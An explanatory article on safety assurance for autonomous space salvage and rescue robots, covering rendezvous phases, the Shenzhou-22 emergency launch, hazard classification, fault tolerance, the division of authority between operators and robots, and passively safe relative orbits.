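# Safety assurance for autonomous salvage and rescue robots in space

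## What salvage and rescue robots do in space

Salvage and rescue robots are spacecraft that approach other craft in orbit to inspect, grip, move, repair or return them, or to help people aboard. Automated docking dates from 1967, and some of this work is now commercial. A commercial robot can attach itself to an ageing communications satellite and steer it for years. Automated approach and docking are also needed when a crew loses its return capsule and a replacement has to fly up empty. Safety assurance means showing that such a robot will not do harm, which gets harder as human supervision decreases.

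The robotic craft that does the work is called the servicer, and the object it approaches is called the target. A cooperative target has a docking fixture, markers that a camera can find, steady control of its attitude (the way it points) and a radio link to the servicer. An uncooperative target has none of these. A dead satellite may also tumble, and engineers may have only old drawings from which to judge its present shape.

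Many targets are only partly cooperative. The Intelsat satellites that Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicles caught had no docking fixture, but their operators could still hold them steady and communicate with them. A target can also become less cooperative. A crewed capsule whose electronics fail still has its docking port but can no longer hold itself steady, so planners need to know what the target can still do at the time of the mission.

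### A mission in order

A mission starts with launch and phasing. The rocket has to put the servicer into the same orbital plane as the target, because changing plane afterwards takes a lot of fuel. *Shenzhou 22 launches uncrewed to Chinese Tiangong space station* (Davenport, 2025) describes how China's uncrewed Shenzhou-22 capsule went into an orbit inclined 41.47 degrees to the equator to match the Tiangong station's, then manoeuvred to match its height of 386 by 391 km.

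Phasing closes the remaining gap along the orbit. A lower orbit takes less time to complete, so a servicer below the target gains on it every lap. The period of a circular orbit is T = 2π√(a³/μ), where a is the distance from Earth's centre and μ is a constant for Earth's gravity. In an illustrative case with the target at 390 km and the servicer at 300 km, the periods are about 92.4 and 90.5 minutes, and the servicer gains roughly 7.2 degrees per lap. It would catch up in a little over three hours if it started 15 degrees behind, but would need about 19 hours if it started 90 degrees behind. A rescue planner may therefore have to choose between waiting for a better-placed target and accepting a longer chase.

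During the far approach, the servicer switches from ground tracking and satellite navigation to measuring the target with its own sensors. The close approach covers the last few kilometres. Engineers call this deliberate manoeuvring near another object proximity operations. The servicer pauses at hold points, planned places where it waits until set conditions are met. Around the target lies a keep-out zone, which the servicer may enter only with specific permission. It must estimate the target's pose, meaning the target's position and orientation relative to itself. Planners want a path with passive safety, so that a servicer that loses all thrust drifts without hitting the target for a stated time. They also prepare an abort, a manoeuvre that ends the approach and takes the servicer to a safe distance. NASA's DART spacecraft collided with its target during close approach in 2005.

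The servicer then captures the target, either by docking or by gripping it with an arm, as Northrop Grumman's Mission Robotic Vehicle is designed to do. Capture changes the mass, the balance point and the flexibility of the structure the servicer has to steer. If the target's own control system is still running, the two spacecraft can push against each other. The servicer can also no longer drift clear, so its last easy chance to stop is in the seconds before contact.

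The servicer then tows the target, repairs it, or stays attached as a substitute engine, depending on the job. If it later releases the target, it goes through proximity operations again, with the same risk of collision.

### Property and people

If a salvage mission fails, operators can lose the target, the servicer and any revenue or science the target could still have produced. A collision can also scatter fragments that endanger other operators' satellites. In a rescue, the target has people aboard, and a hard contact could kill them.

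Delay also tends to be more dangerous in a rescue than in salvage. A salvage operator who distrusts a sensor reading can usually back away and try again next week, using some extra fuel, unless the target is losing altitude or spinning faster. But a stranded crew has a fixed amount of oxygen. An abort that is obviously right in salvage might be fatal in a rescue, so a safety rule written for one can't be applied unchanged to the other.

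The table gives a selection of missions of both kinds.

| Date | Mission | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1967 | Kosmos 186 and 188 | Two uncrewed Soviet craft made the first automated docking |
| January 1978 | Progress 1 | An uncrewed cargo craft docked with the Salyut 6 station |
| July 1998 | ETS-VII | A Japanese satellite released its own target and docked with it again |
| April 2005 | DART | A NASA craft hit the satellite it was approaching |
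| 2007 | Orbital Express | Two US craft transferred fuel and a battery in orbit |
| February 2020 | Mission Extension Vehicle-1 | A commercial servicer docked with Intelsat 901 and took over its steering |
| April 2021 | Mission Extension Vehicle-2 | A second servicer did the same for Intelsat 10-02 |
| January 2022 | Shijian-21 | A Chinese craft towed a dead navigation satellite to a disposal orbit |
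| February 2023 | Soyuz MS-23 | An uncrewed capsule replaced one with a coolant leak at the International Space Station |
| November 2025 | Shenzhou-22 | An uncrewed capsule replaced one with a cracked window at Tiangong |
| January 2026 | Shenzhou-20 | The damaged capsule landed with nobody aboard |

Newer servicers such as LINK and Otter 24C are built for the same kind of work. Most of the targets in the table were cooperative, or nearly so. The clear exception is Shijian-21's target, a dead satellite with nobody aboard. The flights that helped people all went to working space stations, so the record includes no robotic rescue of a crew from a drifting, uncooperative craft.

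### Shenzhou-20 and Shenzhou-22

The best recent example of a rescue began in early November 2025, when Chen Dong, commander of the Shenzhou-20 crew, was making final checks on the capsule due to take him and two colleagues home from Tiangong, China's space station. He saw a small triangle on the viewport. *'Some of the cracks had penetrated through'* (David, 2026) reports an interview in which Chen recalled briefly wondering whether a leaf had stuck to the outside. The crew examined the spot with a 40-times microscope normally used for inspecting spacesuits and saw that some of the cracks went right through the pane.

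Shenzhou-20's window has three layers. The outer one is part of the heat protection, and the two inner ones hold the cabin pressure. Davenport notes that the inner panes were not rated for direct exposure to the heat and plasma of re-entry. Simulations and wind-tunnel tests showed that the crack could spread, damage the seals and put cabin pressure at risk, according to City News Service's *How China Responded to Shenzhou-20's Window Crack* (2025). Engineers blamed a piece of debris probably less than a millimetre wide. By 8 November they had ruled the capsule unsafe for a crew.

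The station, which normally houses three people, now held six, and its only sound capsule, Shenzhou-21, had three seats. Planners could launch a replacement capsule first or send the older crew home in the newer crew's capsule. Launching first would have required moving another vehicle to free a docking port. They chose to return the crew first, and Chen and his colleagues landed in Shenzhou-21 on 14 November. Accounts differ on how much supplies mattered. Davenport says the crew had to leave because of the station's supply situation, but Chinese officials quoted by City News Service said that food was sufficient and a few extra days made no difference.

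The choice moved the danger from one crew to the other. Hallam (2025) points out in *China sends replacement transport to Tiangong space station* that for 11 days the three astronauts who stayed behind had no craft fit to bring them home. If a fire or a leak had forced them out, they would have had only the capsule with the cracked window.

Shenzhou-22 launched without a crew at 04:11 UTC on 25 November and docked automatically at 07:50. It carried food, medical supplies and a device for reinforcing the damaged window. Technicians in Beijing monitored the flight, and the astronauts opened the hatch from their side with keys kept on the station for emergencies. This was the easiest kind of docking to automate, because a new capsule was approaching a steady, fully cooperative port. People made all the difficult judgements about whether the crack was dangerous, who should go home first and how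 much risk the remaining crew should bear.

Reports give the response time as either 16 or 20 days, and both figures are sound because they cover different periods. The 20 days run from the discovery of the damage, dated 5 November, to the launch on the 25th. Xinhua's *Chinese space professionals advance exploration with rigor, innovation* (2026) counts this way, as does a China Manned Space Agency statement reported in Fan's *China successfully completes 1st emergency launch to country's space station* (2025). The 16 days cover launch preparation alone. City News Service reports that China activated its emergency plan on 10 November, which is 16 days before the launch if both the first and last days are counted. Sources disagree on the discovery date. City News Service gives 5 November, a day before the planned return, while David gives the 4th, with the return planned for the 5th. They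 also disagree on the normal preparation time, for which Hallam cites an agency official's figure of 45 days and Fan cites state television's "over 30".

China could respond quickly because it keeps one capsule and rocket in reserve while another pair flies, an arrangement it calls a rolling backup. Shenzhou-22 was already at the launch site when the trouble started.

The damaged capsule landed on 19 January 2026 with the reinforcement fitted and its exterior "generally intact", but this doesn't prove that it would have been safe for the crew in November, before the repair. Landing without a crew also created a small hazard, because an astronaut normally releases the main parachute by hand after touchdown. The ground team had to reach the capsule and cut the parachute away before the wind could drag the capsule. Shenzhou-22 served as the return vehicle for the crew that had waited, and undocked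 with them on 29 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's Shenzhou-22 spaceship undocks from space station combination* (2026).

### Is there a rescue gap?

China had a spare capsule and a plan for using it. Whether anyone could do the same for a US crew has been in dispute since Cates (2021) argued that neither the US government nor commercial operators had a plan for reaching the crew of a disabled spacecraft in time, close to Earth or farther out. Grant Cates is an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded US research organisation, and once ran a space shuttle ground crew. He bases his argument largely on what NASA used to do. NASA prepared a rescue craft for each crew of the Skylab station in 1973 and 1974, and spent a week readying one for an actual rescue when thrusters failed on a docked Apollo spacecraft. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, it required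 a rescue plan for every shuttle flight to the International Space Station. For the last flight to the Hubble telescope, which could not use the station as a refuge, it kept a second shuttle ready to launch. The Aerospace Corporation's *2024 Space Safety Compendium* (2024) repeated Cates's claim almost unchanged.

The claim is too broad if read literally, because capsules docked at the International Space Station also serve as lifeboats. The Space Review's *Planning for space rescue* (2025) describes how NASA sent Boeing's faulty Starliner capsule home empty in 2024, and the station crew set up temporary places for its two astronauts in a SpaceX Dragon until another Dragon arrived. The claim is much stronger for craft that fly alone. The plan for Inspiration4, a private orbital flight in 2021, was to replace the capsule's docking port with a window, and Cates observes that this removed any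 chance of a rescue.

He sorts the remedies by how long the crew can survive. If there is almost no time, the crew needs its own lifeboat. With slightly more time, a rescue craft already in orbit might reach them, and he suggests that a robotic one could wait there for long periods. If the crew can survive for days, a launch from the ground becomes possible. He adds that with more than 120 orbital launches expected worldwide in a year, some rocket is on average within about three days of launch. However, that rocket would also have to be able to lift a crew capsule, a capsule would have to be available, and the launch site would have to suit the orbit.

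Cates estimates that a disabled craft might keep its crew alive for a week or two at most. China's Shenzhou-22 needed 16 days of preparation with the hardware already on site, although a Chinese official had said in 2021 that a backup could fly within 10. The Tiangong crew could wait because they were living in a working station, but a crew alone in a capsule might well have died before the spacecraft was ready.

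To fill the gap, a November 2023 report from RAND, a US policy research organisation, proposed a Space Rescue Service (SRS) to help people stranded in low Earth orbit or even at the Moon (Howell, 2023, *'Space Rescue Service' needed for coming space tourism era, report argues*). One model is the international office that coordinates submarine rescue. Jan Osburg, who wrote the report, thought such a service might be a decade or more away. He later said he was not convinced the US government had to run it, and suggested a small study office as a first step (David, 2024, *US needs 'space rescue service' to help astronauts in distress, experts say*). A panel that Osburg and Cates moderated at a 2022 industry conference had listed "Is an SRS actually needed?" among the questions to settle (ASCEND, 2023).

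The main alternative to rescue craft is to make the crewed spacecraft itself safer. Wayne Monteith, then head of the US Federal Aviation Administration's space office, told *Aerospace America* (2021) that he did not expect to see standby rescue craft during his career. If his office came to regulate passenger safety, he said, it would more likely look at what can be controlled, namely how redundant the life support is and how much spare air and water the capsule carries. NASA gave the magazine a similar answer about its Orion capsule, pointing to multiple ways of aborting a mission and to backup systems of different design. Apollo 13 gives this view some support. Planners in 1964 had seen that the lunar lander could serve as a lifeboat and added 10 to 15 per cent to its supplies. Six years later, the lander kept the crew alive when no rescue from Earth was possible.

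Redundancy on board is probably the better first investment. It works within minutes and at any distance, and Cates himself accepts that some accidents kill too quickly for any rescue. But spare oxygen cannot repair a cracked window or a punctured heat shield. In those cases, extra supplies give the crew more time, which helps only if another craft is coming.

No one appears to have created a standing rescue service since Cates wrote. The closest is China's rolling backup, which predates the debate, covers one station and depends on Chinese hardware. In early 2025, Brian Weeden of the Aerospace Corporation still described the US effort as being in a "call-to-action phase", and no agency had the lead. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the 1968 Rescue Agreement do not require anyone to build a rescue craft. Later in 2025, Cates, Osburg and a colleague presented a blueprint for sharing data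 before launch, naming a rescue coordinator and using rockets already scheduled to fly (*Aerospace America*, 2025). It drew on a US military exercise that had put a small satellite into orbit and working in 27 hours, a much easier job than launching a crew capsule. Brand Griffin, an engineer designing a one-person spacecraft, objected that the blueprint did not compare launching from the ground with basing rescuers in orbit, and that ground launch was not a credible option for the Moon or Mars. In 2026, after the Shenzhou-20 capsule had landed, Osburg was still arguing for rescue capabilities to be in place before an emergency.

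## Deciding which actions need a human

In the Shenzhou-22 rescue, software handled the docking and people made the difficult judgements. Planners must make a similar division before launch, deciding for each action the robot might take who may start it and who may stop it. The answer depends on what the action could harm, how quickly, and whether anyone could undo it. An action is unsupervised if the robot selects it and carries it out with no human able to stop it in time.

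### Listing and rating the hazards

Analysts usually start from the harms and work back to the causes. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful initial list of harms: collisions, running out of fuel, structural damage, thermal problems and loss of control. Analysts then go through the mission phase by phase and ask how each planned action could lead to one of these. Engineers need more detail than "collision" to act on an entry. For example, "The servicer hits the target because a thruster valve sticks open in the last 20 metres" specifies when the collision happens, what causes it and which part they could redesign.

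*SSP 51721*, NASA's safety requirements document for the International Space Station, requires this kind of analysis for equipment that flies there. The developer should start the analysis at the concept stage and keep it current. For each serious hazard, the developer submits a report to a NASA safety panel on the controls that prevent the harm and how to verify each one. The amount of protection NASA requires depends on the hazard's severity class.

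| Class | Worst harm | What the design must survive | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | A bruise or superficial burn, or the loss of equipment that leads to nothing worse | No fixed number of failures | No fixed number |
| Critical | An injury that needs treatment but does not disable, or the loss of a station module, a docking port or an uncrewed cargo craft | Any one failure or operator error | Two |
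| Catastrophic | Death or disabling injury, or the loss of the station or a crew-carrying craft | Any two failures, two operator errors, or one of each | Three |

Each hazard is classed by the harm it could cause, so one craft can have hazards in several classes. Losing an uncrewed cargo ship is critical, but if that ship could hit the station, the collision hazard is catastrophic. NASA also counts the loss of a crew-carrying craft as catastrophic, the strictest class, even when nobody is aboard. If NASA's rules applied to Shenzhou-22, a replacement capsule launched empty, its loss would therefore be catastrophic.

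These classes fit salvage less well. A collision with a dead satellite far from any crew injures nobody at the time, but the fragments may stay in orbit for years and threaten crewed craft. A salvage planner needs a class for lasting debris, ranked well above ordinary property damage.

### Fault tolerance near a crew

Fault tolerance is the number of independent failures a system can suffer without allowing a given harm. NASA requires a fault tolerance of one for critical hazards and two for catastrophic hazards. The table therefore requires three controls for catastrophic hazards, so that one still works after two have failed.

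This is awkward for thrusters near a station, because they must never fire towards it by mistake but must fire for an abort. To prevent an unwanted burn, a designer might put three valves in a row on the fuel line, any of which can block it. But then a single valve stuck shut prevents the abort burn. Designers usually solve this by adding parallel fuel lines, each with its own row of valves, which adds weight and more parts that can leak. The hazard list therefore needs separate entries for "fires when it shouldn't" and "doesn't fire when it should". Commercial craft that visit the International Space Station, such as Dragon and Cygnus, must also meet the requirements in a separate interface document, SSP 50808.

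The minimum is lower for crewed missions beyond low Earth orbit. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out NASA's rule that these systems must tolerate at least one failure before a catastrophe, with further analysis to decide whether they need to tolerate more. The minimum is lower because every spare part uses mass and power, and the added complexity can make the whole craft less safe. The craft must also survive a mistaken operator action even when one system has already failed. Emergency equipment, including pressure suits, does not count towards the tolerance because it limits the damage from an accident without preventing one. A rescue team therefore could not count the crew's suits as one of its protections against a robot that might puncture the cabin.

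Some parts, such as the wall of a pressurised cabin, cannot practically have a backup. For these, NASA accepts large safety margins and strict testing instead.

A different NASA rule limits what a salvage robot could bring back to the station. Any free-flying item that may return there must be able to make its hazardous systems safe again and confirm that it has done so. A dead satellite with pressurised tanks can't do either, so a robot could not take it to the station under that rule unless someone found another way to make the tanks safe. The robot might still tow it to a disposal orbit.

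### Why two copies of the same software count as one

NASA considers two controls independent only if no single credible failure, event or environment can remove both. Spacecraft often run the same program on several computers and compare the outputs. This makes a broken computer easy to spot because its output differs from the others, but it does not protect against a mistake in the program. Bayt explains that every copy can meet the same unexpected condition, such as a division by zero, at the same moment, leaving no healthy copy to switch to.

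The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its main and backup guidance units ran the same software. The same numeric overflow shut both down within a fraction of a second of each other.

Redundant units give much less protection when they can fail from the same cause. If each of two units fails on one mission in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both fail on one mission in 10,000. If a tenth of each unit's failures instead come from a cause that hits both, the chance of losing both is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, about eleven times higher. Adding a third identical unit lowers the chance of losing them all only to about 0.001, because the shared cause disables the third unit too. When the cause is a mistake in common software, nearly all the failures are shared, so even a second copy adds almost no protection.

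NASA gives designers three ways to deal with this. They can provide a different means of doing the job, which may include different software. They can restart the failed software, if there is time before the harm occurs. For the parts of the flight where neither is possible, they can justify the risk and ask managers to accept it. A restart that takes 40 seconds (an assumed figure) may only delay a servicer at a hold point, but may finish too late if the software fails ten seconds before contact.

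Run-time assurance uses a checked monitor to override an unproven controller. If a servicer's monitor and controller both take the target's pose from one camera, a bad image can cause errors in both at once, even if they run different software. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2025) requires failure detection to be independent of normal control, and gives the use of different sensors as an example.

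### What each method of analysis misses

A reviewer can check a fault-tolerance rule against a design drawing, so the result is hard to dispute. But the rule treats a valve that fails once in ten flights the same as one that fails once in a million. It also helps little when the craft does something dangerous without any part failing.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is. Analysts set out the chains of events that could lead to it, estimate a probability for each link, multiply the probabilities along each chain, and add up the results. This shows which links contribute most to the risk, and so where an extra kilogram of protection would reduce it most. Bayt requires programmes to set limits on the chance of losing the crew or the mission, but warns that calculated values alone cannot show that a system is safe. Salvage robots also lack good data for these calculations,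 because few servicers have flown and nobody has a good estimate of how often vision software mistakes a shadow for an edge.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines a system's commands as well as its parts. Analysts first draw a diagram of who controls what. Hobbs and colleagues describe one such chain, from the operator through mission, path and trajectory planning to the low-level controller and the actuators. For each command, the analysts then ask whether harm could follow if it never comes, comes when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long or stops too soon.

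A command to close a gripper on a tumbling satellite can go wrong in several ways. If the command never comes, the satellite may swing into the open jaws. If it comes before the jaws reach the bracket, they may knock the satellite away. If it comes half a second late, the jaws may close on a solar panel that has rotated into their path. If the motor stops before the latch engages, the two craft may separate with a new spin. Any of these could happen with every motor and computer working properly, perhaps because a correct pose estimate reached the controller too late.

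STPA is probably the best of these methods for listing the hazards of an autonomous servicer, although it can miss whatever the analysts left off their diagram. It also produces no probabilities, so it gives a team with two hundred unsafe commands little help in deciding which to fix first. Once the hazards are listed, fault-tolerance rules can set the minimum protection for each severe one, and probabilities can help the team choose between designs that meet that minimum. Starting with the probabilities is risky because leaving hazards out of the calculation makes the mission look safer than it is.

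### Giving each action its own authority

ECSS has a four-level scale for how much of a mission a spacecraft carries out by itself. Suppose a servicer is waiting 200 metres from its target:

- **E1:** operators control it in real time and send each move, with a few stored commands for safety.
- **E2:** it follows a timed schedule that operators wrote beforehand.
- **E3:** it reacts to events, for example by moving in once its measurement of the tumble has been steady for ten minutes.
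- **E4:** it receives a goal, such as "capture the satellite", and plans and replans the steps itself.

People sometimes give a whole mission one of these labels, but a single label leaves out most of what a safety reviewer needs to know. Most missions would use several levels in a single day. The scale also covers only normal operations, so an E1 mission can still have a fully automatic response to faults. And it describes how the craft chooses its actions, not how much damage they could do. For example, an E4 planner that picks the order in which to photograph a satellite is much less dangerous than an E2 schedule that closes a gripper at a fixed time.

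The rest of the ECSS standard is more useful for assigning authority. It requires that operators be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually. During normal operations, a function they switch off must stay off until they switch it back on. Mission-critical functions need two separate commands, typically one to arm and one to execute. ECSS wrote the standard for uncrewed craft and expects each mission to adapt it, so a rescue mission would have to add its own rules for the people aboard.

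Under NASA's order of preference for reducing hazards, designers should first remove the hazard, then add automatic safety devices, then alarms, and rely on procedures and training last. This suggests that having a person watch everything and press a button when something goes wrong is not the safest approach. NASA is wary of training because it is hard to verify that someone will understand the control and act before the harm occurs. ECSS similarly requires that, even in critical phases, the craft must not need a response from the ground in less time than a limit the mission sets in advance.

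The planner compares the time until harm with the time people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and get a command to the servicer. If people would be too slow, a stop button can't prevent the harm, so they have to decide by the last point where the servicer can still retreat. A person should start any action whose harm is slow but permanent, such as a burn that will bring a satellite down. The robot can start slow, reversible actions itself and report them. Closing a gripper is fast and hard to undo. People can approve the conditions for it in advance, but the robot has to act unsupervised.

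Deciding who may stop the robot needs the same care, because stopping can also be dangerous. If a servicer cuts its thrust while matching a target's tumble, it may drift into the path of a solar panel. Bayt lets crews override high-level automation only where switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe.

### A tumbling satellite with nobody aboard

This example involves a dead satellite in low Earth orbit that turns once every three minutes. We assume that operators need about a minute to notice a problem and get a command to the robot, and that they can do so only while they have a link. The times in the table are also assumed, and "ground" means the operators.

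| Phase | Worst harm | Time until harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who holds authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phasing and far approach | Wasted fuel, or a close pass by another satellite | Hours to days | Yes, at a cost in fuel | Ground starts each burn; ground or servicer stops it |
| Inspection from a hold point | Collision and debris | About an hour on a passively safe path | Yes, by backing away | Servicer starts; ground or servicer stops |
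| Entry to the keep-out zone | Collision and debris | Several minutes | Yes, by backing away | Ground starts; ground or servicer stops |
| Final approach and matching the tumble | Collision and debris | 5 to 20 seconds | Only while a clear escape path exists | Servicer starts within the ground's permission; servicer stops |
| Gripping | Broken parts, or a new and faster tumble | Under a second | Only partly, since opening the jaws does not restore the old motion | Ground arms for a limited period; servicer chooses the moment or declines |
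| Stopping the tumble | The grip tears loose | 10 to 60 seconds | Partly, by easing off | Ground approves the plan; servicer starts and stops within load limits |
| Disposal burn | Debris falls on people, or the pair hits another satellite | Minutes to days | Not once the orbit dips far enough into the atmosphere | Ground starts with two commands; ground or servicer stops under rules set beforehand |
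| Release, if planned | The craft drift back together | Minutes | Only by another capture | Ground starts with two commands; servicer backs away |

The most important decision for a human is whether to let the servicer enter the keep-out zone. After entry, any harm would happen faster than the assumed one-minute response, so a ground abort is worth having but can't count as a hazard control. Before giving permission, the operators need to see the tumble measurement, the remaining fuel and the state of the abort system. They should also set an expiry time for the permission so that the servicer can't use it after conditions have changed.

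Different phases of this mission suit different ECSS autonomy levels. The disposal burn could follow a schedule written on the ground (E2), while the final approach needs at least E3 because the servicer has to react to the satellite's motion.

### The same rescue with people aboard

The rows change if the satellite is instead a capsule that has lost attitude control, with the same tumble, three people inside and an assumed 30 hours of breathable air. The inspection row changes least, although every hour spent taking pictures now uses up air.

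| Phase | What changes | New authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phasing and far approach | Waiting can kill, so the 30 hours become a deadline | Ground still approves burns; one named person may call off the rescue |
| Entry to the keep-out zone | A collision could kill the crew | Ground starts, with the crew's agreement if they can communicate; ground, crew or servicer can order a retreat |
| Final approach | An abort uses time as well as fuel | Servicer may retreat to a hold point, but may not abandon the rescue |
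| Gripping | The jaws could puncture the cabin | Ground arms the gripper only after the crew confirm they are ready, if they can communicate |
| Stopping the tumble | Sudden motion could injure the crew | Servicer works to lower limits; the crew can ask it to ease off |
| Disposal burn and release | Either could doom anyone still inside | Servicer blocks both until ground confirms that the capsule is empty |

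For deep-space missions, Bayt requires that a crew be able to monitor an uncrewed craft approaching them and, at a minimum, tell it to hold, continue or break away. The crew must keep this control after docking until the joined craft are steady. The human-rating rules also cover systems attached to a crewed craft while people are present, so a salvage servicer would have to meet those rules once it took hold of an occupied craft. But a capsule in trouble may have no power or radio to send the commands. A rescue design therefore can't rely on the crew's stop command unless the servicer brings a way for them to send it.

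One of these NASA documents covers equipment for the station and the other covers NASA missions farther out, so neither would bind a robot sent to a private capsule in low Earth orbit. The station's requirement for three controls is the better starting point, because a collision could kill everyone in the capsule. But if the only servicer within reach has two controls, refusing to send it could be more dangerous than sending it. NASA has formal procedures that let senior managers accept departures from its safety rules. A rescue service would need its own procedure, with a named person able to decide within hours, and the robot should not be able to grant itself an exception.

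## Planning an approach that stays safe after a failure

In the tumbling-satellite example, operators had about an hour to react while the servicer inspected its target, but only seconds during the final approach. Much of that difference comes from the path, because a servicer that loses all thrust will drift clear of the target on some paths and come round to hit it on others. Planners can use a short set of equations to predict which will happen on a given path.

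### How a craft moves near its target

Engineers measure the servicer's position from the target. Here x is the distance above the target, y is the distance ahead of it along its direction of flight, and z is the distance to one side of its orbital plane. These axes turn with the target as it circles the Earth. The servicer's motion then follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, which Sportelli, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, use in this form:

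ẍ − 2nẏ − 3n²x = p

ÿ + 2nẋ = q

z̈ + n²z = r

One dot means speed in that direction and two dots mean acceleration. The thrusters supply the accelerations p, q and r along x, y and z. The target's angular speed is n = 2π/T, where T is the time it takes to complete one orbit. In a 5,600-second orbit, roughly 440 km up, n is about 0.00112 radians per second.

The 3n²x term pulls a craft below the target further down and pushes one above it further up. The terms containing 2n link height to motion along the orbit, so changing one disturbs the other. Sideways motion is independent of both, and a craft with an offset in z swings back and forth through the orbital plane.

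The model assumes that the target's orbit is circular or nearly circular and that the two craft are close together. It treats the curved orbit as a straight line, which causes a height error of about 7 cm when the craft are 1 km apart, 7 m at 10 km and 730 m at 100 km. It also leaves out air drag and the Earth's bulge, so planners use it for the last few kilometres and check the result in a fuller simulation.

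When a servicer behind the target fires its thrusters to back away, it moves back at first. But the lost speed drops it into a lower, faster orbit, so it soon gains on the target and passes underneath. If it speeds up towards the target instead, it climbs and eventually falls behind.

With the thrusters off, the servicer's gain on the target over one orbit is −12πx₀ − 3Tv₀. Here x₀ is its height relative to the target when thrust ends, and v₀ is its forward speed relative to the target. Three small differences in starting state give very different results:

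- A servicer at rest 10 m below the target moves ahead about 377 m per orbit. It is going too slowly for a circular orbit at its own height, so it sinks to 70 m below the target after half an orbit before rising to 10 m again.
- A servicer on a circular orbit 10 m lower is already moving forward at 1.7 cm/s. It stays 10 m below and moves ahead about 94 m per orbit.
- A servicer at the target's own height with a backward speed error of 1 cm/s moves ahead about 168 m per orbit. It sinks 36 m on the way and then returns to the target's height.

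### When a dead servicer hits the target

The table applies these cases to a servicer that dies 50 m behind its target. Distances are between the centres of the two craft.

| State when thrust fails | Passes the target after | Distance below as it passes | Position after one orbit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At rest, 10 m below | 27 minutes | 47 m | 327 m ahead, 10 m below |
| On a circular orbit 10 m lower | 50 minutes | 10 m | 44 m ahead, 10 m below |
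| At the target's height, moving back at 1 cm/s | 38 minutes | 33 m | 118 m ahead, at the same height |

The circular orbit is the most dangerous of the three here, although it looks the calmest, because the servicer passes directly under the target. A long solar panel on either craft could span a 10 m gap.

Starting further away doesn't always help. If the servicer with the 1 cm/s error fails 168 m behind the target, it passes about 13 m beneath the target, rises in front of it and then moves back into it, 93 minutes after the failure. Parking beside the target is worse, because a servicer that fails at rest 10 m to one side swings into the target's position a quarter of an orbit later, after 23 minutes.

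A servicer that fails at a hold point directly behind the target, at the same height, can drift towards it because drag usually differs between two craft. Equations that ignore this difference predict that the servicer will stay where it is. If drag slows the servicer by one millionth of a metre per second squared more than the target (an assumed figure), the servicer sinks 10 m and moves 47 m forward in the first orbit. A servicer that started 50 m behind would then be almost directly beneath the target.

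### Relative orbits that stay clear

Planners can avoid most of this by making the servicer circle the target's line of flight, with its height varying as A cos nt and its sideways position as B sin nt. The servicer is then farthest to the side when it crosses the target's height, and farthest above or below when it crosses the orbital plane. If A and B are both 50 m, it stays 50 m from the line of flight, so drifting forwards or backwards along that line can't cause a collision.

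The timing of the sideways motion is essential because, if the sideways position varies as B cos nt instead, height and sideways distance reach zero together twice per orbit. The servicer then crosses the line of flight, and a slow drift could eventually bring the target to the crossing point. *Close-Proximity Operations Design, Analysis, and Validation for Non-Cooperative Targets* (Vasconcelos, Gaggi and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same condition using two vectors, relative eccentricity and relative inclination. The path is safe when the vectors lie along the same line and unsafe when they are at right angles.

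A path like this also tolerates small speed errors. An error of 1 cm/s along the line of flight changes the servicer's height by at most 36 m, so the 50 m path still clears the target by at least 14 m. A 40 m path could clear it by as little as 4 m, which is too close for most pairs of spacecraft.

### Zones, hold points and corridors

The European Space Agency (ESA) wrote its *Guidelines on Safe Close Proximity Operations* for commercial servicing. Standards for docking with crewed craft already existed, but ESA says their safety policies and costs often deter companies. The guidelines developed from a 2018 technical document, according to ESA (2023). A second issue followed in October 2021 and a third in 2024, and ESA is now incorporating them into the ECSS standards.

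The International Rendezvous System Interoperability Standards, which five space agencies published in March 2019, are meant to let craft from different builders work together. They cover crewed operations, fully automated docking and joint missions. The international docking standard, in a revision published by NASA (2022), refers designers to them for the navigation targets that help an approaching craft line up, but this guidance is little help when approaching an uncooperative craft.

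Vasconcelos and colleagues, most of whom work for the engineering company Deimos, applied ESA's approach to ClearSpace-1, a mission designed to capture and remove a piece of debris. Their analysis uses VESPA, a payload adapter that a Vega rocket left in orbit in 2013, as the target. It divides the space around VESPA into two zones:

- The approach zone has a radius of 1 km. The servicer may enter only if it has a continuous, reliable estimate of its position relative to the target on board. Inside, it may follow any path that stays out of the keep-out zone.
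- The keep-out zone has a radius of 6 m. The designers added the radii of the two craft in the worst case and then allowed a 50 per cent margin, which implies that the craft themselves could touch at about 4 m between centres.

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) defines its keep-out zone more loosely. Its standard for servicing missions allows a zone of any shape that encloses the target, once planners have considered how accurately they know the target's orbit and attitude.

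ClearSpace-1's ground team approves entry to each zone. Before the servicer enters the approach zone, the team checks its health, its position estimate and its ability to make short burns. For the keep-out zone, the team also needs a satisfactory inspection of the target, working robotic arms, and proof that the servicer can measure and control its position and orientation. The servicer then decides for itself whether to start the capture.

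The designers chose the hold points to produce that proof. The servicer first waits on the line of flight, then moves off it to a second hold point where the sunlight suits its wide-angle camera, which needs a good view to begin estimating pose. That transfer uses only a position estimate, so completing it wouldn't show that the full system works. The servicer therefore has to hold still at the second point using the full pose estimate while ground controllers check the estimate's errors. It returns to the line of flight and closes in only after that check.

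Inside the keep-out zone, the servicer must follow an approach corridor, which can be narrow. In *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026) simulated an approach based on the same guidelines. Their corridor is a cone whose sides lie 3 degrees from its centre line. The servicer may be only 52 cm off-centre at the edge of their 10 m keep-out zone, and only 12 cm at the final decision point, 2.3 m from the target's centre. A sideways velocity error of 1 cm/s would carry the servicer 52 cm in less than a minute. They aligned the cone with the target's spin axis so that the servicer can match the rotation before going in.

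### Where passive safety ends

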